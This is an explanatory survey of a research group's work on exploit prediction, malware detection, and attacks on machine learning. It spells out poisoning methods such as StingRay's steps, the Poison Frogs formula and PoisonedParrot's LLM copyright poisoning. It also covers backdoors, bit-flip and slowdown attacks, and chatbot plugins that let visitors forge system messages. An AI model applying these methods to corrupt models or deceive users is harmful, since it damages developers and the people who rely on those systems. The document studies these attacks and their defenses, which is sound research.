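The team had faced a similar difficulty in matching another group's results. Bozorgi and colleagues had predicted, with 87.5% precision, proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate a flaw but may never be used in an attack. Sabottke and colleagues could not match this precision on vulnerabilities from 2014. They had one year of data instead of sixteen, and 6.2% of the new vulnerabilities had such exploits in the archive they used, compared with over half of the earlier ones.

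### Adversaries who post false messages

Anyone could open a Twitter account, and almost all of the classifier's data were public. An attacker could therefore work out which features mattered and post misleading tweets, a form of poisoning. In early 2015, 15,000 fake accounts cost less than $300. The researchers defined a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows and can do. In this model, attackers could add any number of tweets but could not delete other people's. The researchers then simulated three adversaries who tampered with both the training and the test data.

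| Adversary | Knowledge and means | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blabbering | Knows nothing about the features or labels and posts random security words | Stayed at 50% or above, even with a million tweets |
| Word copycat | Knows the features and labels and imitates the wording of tweets about exploited flaws | Fell to about 30% |
| Full copycat | Also controls accounts with realistic numbers of followers and friends | Fell to about 20% |

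Precision stayed above the CVSS baseline even against the full copycat, because the fake tweets could not alter the features from vulnerability databases. Sabottke and colleagues proposed accepting tweets only from users with a good record. When they restricted the classifier to the most informative 20% of users, its precision stayed about the same. But they recognized that the fewer accounts the system relies on, the more an attacker gains by hijacking one.

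Companies often keep the features and training data of their security products secret. Dumitraș argued that simulated attacks by a fully informed adversary show how much the safety of these products depends on that secrecy. He and Suciu later used a framework called FAIL to examine attackers with partial knowledge.

### Expected Exploitability

Suciu returned to exploit prediction in *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), this time estimating the probability that someone would develop a functional exploit, whether or not anyone used it in an attack. A functional exploit achieves the full effect a vulnerability allows. The team updated the estimate as new information appeared. CVSS scores, by contrast, rest on analysis done before disclosure, and the public database had published only 9% of them by the day of disclosure.

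The data covered 103,137 vulnerabilities, of which 32,093 had known functional exploits. Suciu and colleagues analyzed written descriptions and proof-of-concept code. Earlier predictors had mostly relied on whether such code existed, which caused many false alarms because much of it merely crashes a program. To study how the code was written, Suciu and colleagues converted programs in four languages into syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together, and measured features such as the number of separate paths through the code. If triggering a flaw already takes complicated code, a full exploit is likely to be complicated too. But complicated code may already contain parts of a full exploit. The classifier learned from past cases how these features related to later exploits.

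They also dealt with a problem that had affected the Twitter labels. A known exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a flaw without one may be exploitable too, because someone may publish an exploit later or keep it secret. Statistical tests on 12 sources of evidence showed that the resulting errors were not random, since each source covered some products or types of flaw better than others. With a training method designed for such errors, performance barely dropped even when evidence for 20% of the exploits was missing.

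One month after disclosure, the new metric reached 86% precision, compared with 49% for the best existing method. It also ranked 15 critical vulnerabilities above 96% of the non-critical ones, while existing metrics ranked them above only 49%. The 86% is not comparable to the Twitter system's 45% because the earlier task was much harder. Only 1.3% of the vulnerabilities in the Twitter study had known real-world attacks, whereas nearly a third of those in the new data had functional exploits.

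The final model did not use features from Twitter because they added little to the prediction of functional exploits. Suciu and colleagues did not try to protect the model against manipulated inputs and left that problem to other research.

### Malware in the laboratory and on real computers

Antivirus companies and researchers often study malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they run a suspicious program and record what it does. Security experts had known for years that the same program might behave differently elsewhere. Dumitraș told CyberWire's *Research Saturday 10.30.21* (2021) that he had wanted to study this for a long time.

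*When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured the differences using 7.6 million records from 5.4 million Windows computers in 113 countries. Erin Avllazagaj was Dumitraș's student, and co-author Leyla Bilge had worked with him on the zero-day study. An antivirus company had collected the records in 2018, while people were using the programs and before anyone knew whether they were malicious. The researchers later identified 2,424 programs as malware, 1,621 as potentially unwanted programs, such as intrusive adware, and 22,443 as harmless. Each had run on at least ten computers.

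They counted each program's actions, such as creating a file or changing a Windows setting, and compared the counts across machines. They used the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because a few unusual computers cannot distort it. The gap was 59 actions for the median malware sample, compared with about 19 for unwanted programs and 8 for harmless ones. The Ramnit worm, for example, tried to gain extra privileges on some Windows 7 computers, which produced a burst of activity that did not occur elsewhere. An analyst who saw only one of those machines might write a detection rule that failed on most others.

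Avllazagaj and colleagues found that file names from three computers covered 90% of a program's executions on average, and that using more than four computers added little. But when they grouped records by similarity, a third of the malware samples fell into more than one group. Methods that sort malware into families from a single run are therefore probably less accurate than they seem. The data covered only programs that earlier antivirus checks had failed to classify, so ordinary malware may vary less. Avllazagaj completed a doctorate in 2024 and joined the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to the SEED Research Group, another Maryland security group.

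Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, used the same field data to find out what this variation does to learned detectors. Yigitcan Kaya, Dumitraș and their colleagues tested three published designs. They trained them either on sandbox records of about 150,000 programs or on records from real computers, and always tested them on programs that had appeared later. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless programs. The best results were:

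| Training records | Test records | Malware detected | After improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | not applicable |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% | about 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% | about 52% |

Part of the drop comes from the choice of programs. On a real computer, simpler checks handle the easy cases first, so the behavioral detector receives only the programs they could not classify. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test a similar mix of programs, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Many earlier studies had also discarded programs on which antivirus products disagreed, and one common rule for doing this would have excluded more than a quarter of the real cases.

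The rest comes largely from behavior. Sandbox records of related malware look much alike, so a detector can learn quirks of the sandbox. Some malware also stops early when it recognizes a sandbox, so the detector learns that a very short record means malware, which isn't true on real computers. The improvements in the last column came partly from training the detectors to give the same answer for different records of the same program.

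Even the better results would leave users with many false alarms. The real-world test set had about 400 malicious programs and 8,100 harmless ones, so a detector that caught 49% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate would find about 196 malicious programs and wrongly flag about 81 harmless ones. The results may slightly overstate the detectors' performance, since the researchers had few malware samples and therefore selected their best models on the test data. The records come from one company in 2018, so the exact rates may differ for newer malware and other products.

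Kaya and colleagues concluded that detectors should train on records from real computers. Antivirus companies can collect such records from their customers, but most researchers cannot. The team therefore released its sandbox data and offered to let other groups test their detectors against the real-world records.

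## Research on attacks against machine learning

Tests of the Twitter exploit predictor had simulated attackers who knew either almost nothing or nearly everything about the classifier. Most real attackers are somewhere in between. Someone attacking a commercial malware detector, for example, may know the published learning algorithm and some of the features, but not the private training data. In a 2018 position paper with Yigitcan Kaya, Radu Mărginean and Octavian Suciu, Dumitraș argued that research on machine learning needed precise definitions of the adversary, as cryptography already had.

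### The FAIL threat model

Suciu led the study that turned this argument into experiments. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell the name of the model:

- Features: which of the classifier's features the attacker knows. A malware detector might use reputation scores that its maker never publishes.
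- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method, its settings and the trained model.
- Instances: which of the training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change. Anyone can post tweets about a vulnerability, for instance, but few people can edit the databases that describe it.

An attacker with partial knowledge can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and hope that the attack also works on the real classifier. Earlier studies of how attacks transfer between models had mostly varied the algorithm rather than the features.

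To study poisoning under these limits, the team built an attack called StingRay. It makes a classifier misjudge one chosen item, the target, while performance on everything else stays nearly the same. The attacker cannot choose the labels of training examples, because the people who build a malware detector decide which files count as malicious. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, StingRay works as follows:

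1. It picks a harmless app that resembles the target.
2. It adds a few of the target's features to that app, such as permissions the target requests. The experiments added ten.
3. It discards the altered app if training on it would noticeably harm the classifier's overall performance.
4. It retrains the substitute model with the altered apps collected so far, and repeats the process until the model misjudges the target or the number of apps reaches a limit. The limit was 425, or 0.5% of the training set.

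The attack fails if the altered apps look malicious to whoever labels them, so the researchers built thousands of them and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They had made 11,847 of these from apps that VirusTotal still rated harmless, and it rated 89% of those altered versions harmless too.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, StingRay succeeded against 70% of targets in an image classifier, 50% in the Android malware detector and 34% in a system that predicts data breaches. Against the Twitter exploit predictor, where the attacker had limited leverage, it succeeded only 6% of the time. The classifiers' overall performance never fell by more than about 3%. An existing defense, which rejects training examples that individually make a classifier worse, caught none of the poisoned Android apps because each did little harm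 alone.

The researchers then limited the attacker along one dimension at a time. They also tested an existing evasion attack, JSMA, on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the real classifier. In the poisoning tests, the attacker went ahead with an attack only if it had first worked on the substitute model.

| Limit on the attacker | Evasion, handwritten digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android malware |
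|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some features unknown | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Different algorithm or settings | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Only part of the training data | 18% | 68% | 27% |
| Control over only some features | 4–80% | 70–78% | 32% |

The limits differed in severity across the columns. In the fourth row, for example, the Android attacker had 10% of the training data, while the other two had 70%. Even so, secret features clearly gave strong protection in the first and third columns. They also misled the attacker about how well the attack worked. With 32% of the pixels hidden, 67% of the evasion attempts succeeded on the substitute model but only 3% on the real one.

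The attacker's knowledge made little difference to poisoning the photograph classifier. Attackers who could alter only part of an image did slightly better, and Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous. Keeping its features secret may therefore help a malware detector far more than an image classifier, whose features are the pixels themselves.

The evasion results contradicted an earlier study of JSMA, in which over 80% of attacks transferred. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacker in that study enlarged its training data, which made the substitute model unusually similar to the real one. They tested evasion with only one attack on one small network, so their results do not show that evasion attacks generally transfer poorly.

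### Poison Frogs

In the same year, Suciu and Dumitraș worked on a second poisoning attack with Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland. Ali Shafahi and W. Ronny Huang jointly led the work. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) uses the term "clean-label" for an attack in which the attacker has no control over the labels and the poisoned examples look correctly labelled even to an expert. An attacker could leave such images on the web and wait for someone to collect them for training.

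StingRay also met this condition, but in its image experiments the poisons had to make up at least an eighth of each batch of training images. Poison Frogs required poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data. It assumes an attacker who knows the network and its parameters but not the training data.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular airplane as a frog. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a frog and computes a poison p:

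p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the airplane), b is the base image (the frog), and x is the poison image that the attacker adjusts. The function f(x) gives the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, which represent the image's general features. The first term makes the poison resemble the airplane in those features, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between them. A person labels the result a frog. When the network trains on it, the boundary between the classes shifts to include the poison among the frogs, and the nearby airplane may end up there too, without the attacker having to alter the airplane picture.

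The attack worked best on transfer learning, in which developers reuse a network trained for another task and retrain only its last layer. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 images of each, plus one poisoned image. They repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets, and every attack succeeded. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so the developer would have had little reason to suspect an attack. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

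Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. The last layer of their model had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

When they retrained all the layers, a single poison failed. The earlier layers adjusted until the network again represented the poison as a frog and still grouped the target airplane with other airplanes. The researchers then made 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. This succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with unusual airplanes that were already hard for the network to classify. The blended target was more noticeable in some pairs of classes than in others, so a careful labeler might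 have caught some of the poisons.

StingRay and Poison Frogs were early work on poisoning, and later attacks soon removed some of their limits. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Chen Zhu made poisons that work on networks the attacker has not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from scratch. Poisoning has since become a concern for large language models, which learn from more web text than anyone can check. According to *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025), these models had no established general-purpose defense against poisoning at the time.

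### Bit flips, overthinking and slowdowns

Sanghyun Hong and Kaya led work on attacks that do not alter the training data. Dumitraș had injected faults into distributed systems at Carnegie Mellon, and *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when a fault changes a neural network in a computer's memory. Hong led this study with collaborators at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

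Neural networks had a reputation for tolerating such damage. In an earlier experiment, random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters had reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. But an attacker can look for the most damaging error. Computers usually store a parameter as 32 bits, some of which encode an exponent. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Changing one of the less important bits turns it into 0.15625828, but changing the highest bit of the exponent turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, which can overwhelm the rest of the network's calculations.

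Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. In a typical model, nearly half the parameters contained a bit that, if flipped, would cut accuracy by more than 10%. Most models had at least one bit that would cut it by over 90%. Testing every bit of the largest network would have taken about 942 days, so the researchers tested only a sample of the parameters in the biggest models.

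An attacker could flip bits with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses some memory locations until the electrical stress corrupts others. The attacker must run a program on the same physical machine as the victim, which can happen when both rent space from a cloud provider. In simulated cloud attacks, the model's accuracy fell by up to 99% even when the attacker knew nothing about the model. Capping the values that pass between layers reduced the share of vulnerable parameters in one network from 47% to 3%, but such changes often require retraining and do not stop Rowhammer itself.

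Kaya led a study of a different weakness, which *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) calls "overthinking". A network overthinks when it keeps computing after an early layer already contains enough information for a correct answer. To detect this, the researchers attached small classifiers at six points inside standard image networks. They found that 95% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not need the whole network, compared with 69% in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

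The extra computation could also do harm, since in up to half of a network's mistakes, an inner classifier had given the correct answer before later layers changed it. The team therefore let the network stop as soon as an inner classifier was confident enough. This cut the average computation by more than half on CIFAR-10, usually without loss of accuracy. It also weakened a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training, which made a network label images with a small white square as dogs. Stopping early raised the network's accuracy on such images from 12% to 84%.

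Attackers can also exploit early exits. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) presents DeepSloth, an attack that makes barely visible changes to an image so that each inner classifier assigns similar probabilities to all the classes and none is confident enough to stop the computation. Ordinary evasion attacks tend to make the network confidently wrong, so they do not slow it down and may even make it stop earlier.

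DeepSloth removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. It also made responses 1.5 to 5 times slower in a system where a small device handles easy images and sends hard ones to a remote server. The attacker has to alter the images before the network receives them, for instance by taking over a camera, and the strongest results came from attacks with full knowledge of the network. A single alteration reused on every image removed only 5–45% of the benefit. Training the network on altered images, a standard defense against evasion, helped only a little.

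### Language models and copyright

Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess, another Maryland researcher, led two studies of language models and copyright. Dumitraș was not an author of either, but Kaya contributed to one, PoisonedParrot, and Goldstein to the other.

PoisonedParrot addresses a possible fraud in which a copyright holder who wants to sue a developer plants material that makes a model reproduce a text that was never in its training data. The attacker divides the text into overlapping fragments of a few words and asks an ordinary language model to write a new paragraph around each one. The paragraphs look harmless, and a filter that searches for copies of the original would probably miss them.

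Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 passages of 32 words each. When 2% of the passages (about 800) were poisons, the model reproduced the target text about as well as if it had trained on 30 exact copies. This is less surprising given that a 32-word passage contains 28 overlapping five-word fragments, so 800 poisons would repeat each fragment nearly 30 times.

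The attack also distorted tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. The researchers set one such test just strictly enough to classify the target, correctly, as absent. At that setting, the test detected 84% of the training passages on a clean model but under 2% on a model poisoned with seven-word fragments. A developer would therefore find it very hard to prove that the text was not in the training data.

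The researchers measured copying by generating 10,000 continuations and scoring the one closest to the original, so an ordinary user would see a close copy much less often. The experiments also used fine-tuning on a small data set, and supplying 2% of the text for training a large model from scratch would be far harder. The team built a prototype filter, ParrotTrap, that removed the poisons with high accuracy.

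The other study, *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues, 2024), tested whether watermarks can prevent copying. The watermarks divide a model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) and favor the green ones, so a detector can recognize the model's output by its excess of green tokens. The watermark adds a number δ to the score of each green token, which multiplies its odds against a red token by e^δ. With δ = 10, the value in most of the experiments, this factor is about 22,000. A memorized passage usually contains many red tokens, so the model becomes very unlikely to reproduce it word for word.

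The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. For a text of n tokens,

probability = perplexity^(−n)

In one test with Llama-30B, the watermark raised the lowest perplexity among the memorized passages to 5.1 times its original value. This makes exact reproduction of a 32-token passage 5.1³², or about 4 × 10²², times less likely. Near-copies are harder to prevent, though a strong watermark also made the output less similar to heavily memorized texts. Stronger watermarks also reduced the quality of ordinary writing, but more slowly than they reduced copying.

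Watermarks lowered the accuracy of tests for whether a text was in the training data by up to 16%, which could make it harder for copyright holders to detect unauthorized use. The team recovered some of the lost accuracy by adjusting one test to account for the watermark, but this requires knowing how the watermark works.

Kaya moved to the University of California, Santa Barbara, on an Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Fellowship. There he co-wrote a study of 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the study for 2026. Eight of the plugins let visitors forge earlier messages in the conversation, including system messages. These forgeries made attempts to misuse the chatbots three to eight times more effective.

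### Defenses and their costs

Panaitescu-Liess and Kaya jointly led *Like Oil and Water* (2024), a study with Dumitraș and other colleagues on why defenses against poisoning can harm minorities in the data. The study compares two kinds of method that treat hard-to-learn examples in opposite ways. Group robustness methods aim to make a model accurate for small groups as well as large ones. If nobody has labelled the groups, some of these methods give more weight to examples that are hard for the model to learn. Many poisoning defenses remove similar examples.

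One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model with extra copies of them added to the data. The researchers tested it on pictures of land birds and water birds, in which water birds on land were the smallest group. It selected about 95% of that group for copying, but also over 98% of the poisons. On a set of celebrity portraits, a backdoor attack succeeded 0.3% of the time when the researchers kept the method from copying poisons, and 97.7% of the time when they did not.

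The defense EPIc, by contrast, stopped the backdoor attack on the portraits but removed many pictures of the smallest group, blond men. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing that group. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, stayed at 94% and so would not have shown the damage. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem.

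Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poisons made by reversing the labels of easy examples will nearly always be harder to learn than minority examples. A method that gives extra weight to every example above a certain difficulty will therefore give it to the poisons too. The theorem does not show whether a method could discard only the hardest examples and keep the minority ones. In the experiments, EPIc removed poisons and minority examples at similar rates.

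DRSM (2024) is a certified malware classifier, meaning that it offers a mathematical guarantee against a defined set of attacks. It adapts MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and limits how much any one stretch of bytes can affect the classification. Shoumik Saha led the work, with Wenxiao Wang, Kaya, Soheil Feizi and Dumitraș. Saha joined Dumitraș's group as a doctoral student in August 2022 and moved to Feizi's laboratory at Maryland a year later.

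*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains a closely related method. It divides a file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately, and takes the majority verdict. An attacker who changes k chunks can reverse at most k votes, and each reversed vote reduces the majority's lead by two. The verdict is therefore certain to stay the same if

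votes for "malicious" − votes for "harmless" > 2k

If the attacker overwrites one continuous block no longer than a chunk, the block can overlap at most two chunks, so a lead of more than four votes is enough.

In the FAIL model, such a guarantee limits only the attacker's leverage. It holds even if the attacker knows the features, the algorithm and all the training data. DRSM's guarantee covers changes to continuous stretches of bytes, so an attacker who scatters changes throughout a file may escape it. The guarantee also ensures only that the verdict will not change, so a program that DRSM originally misclassified remains misclassified.

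Saha reports that DRSM was only slightly less accurate than the original classifier. The team tested it against nine attacks and found some resistance even to attacks the guarantee doesn't cover. The team also collected 15,500 recent harmless programs for other researchers, who often have trouble obtaining them. Later work on such guarantees includes *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), which cites DRSM and compares an ordinary classifier with a smoothed one on clean and noisy data.
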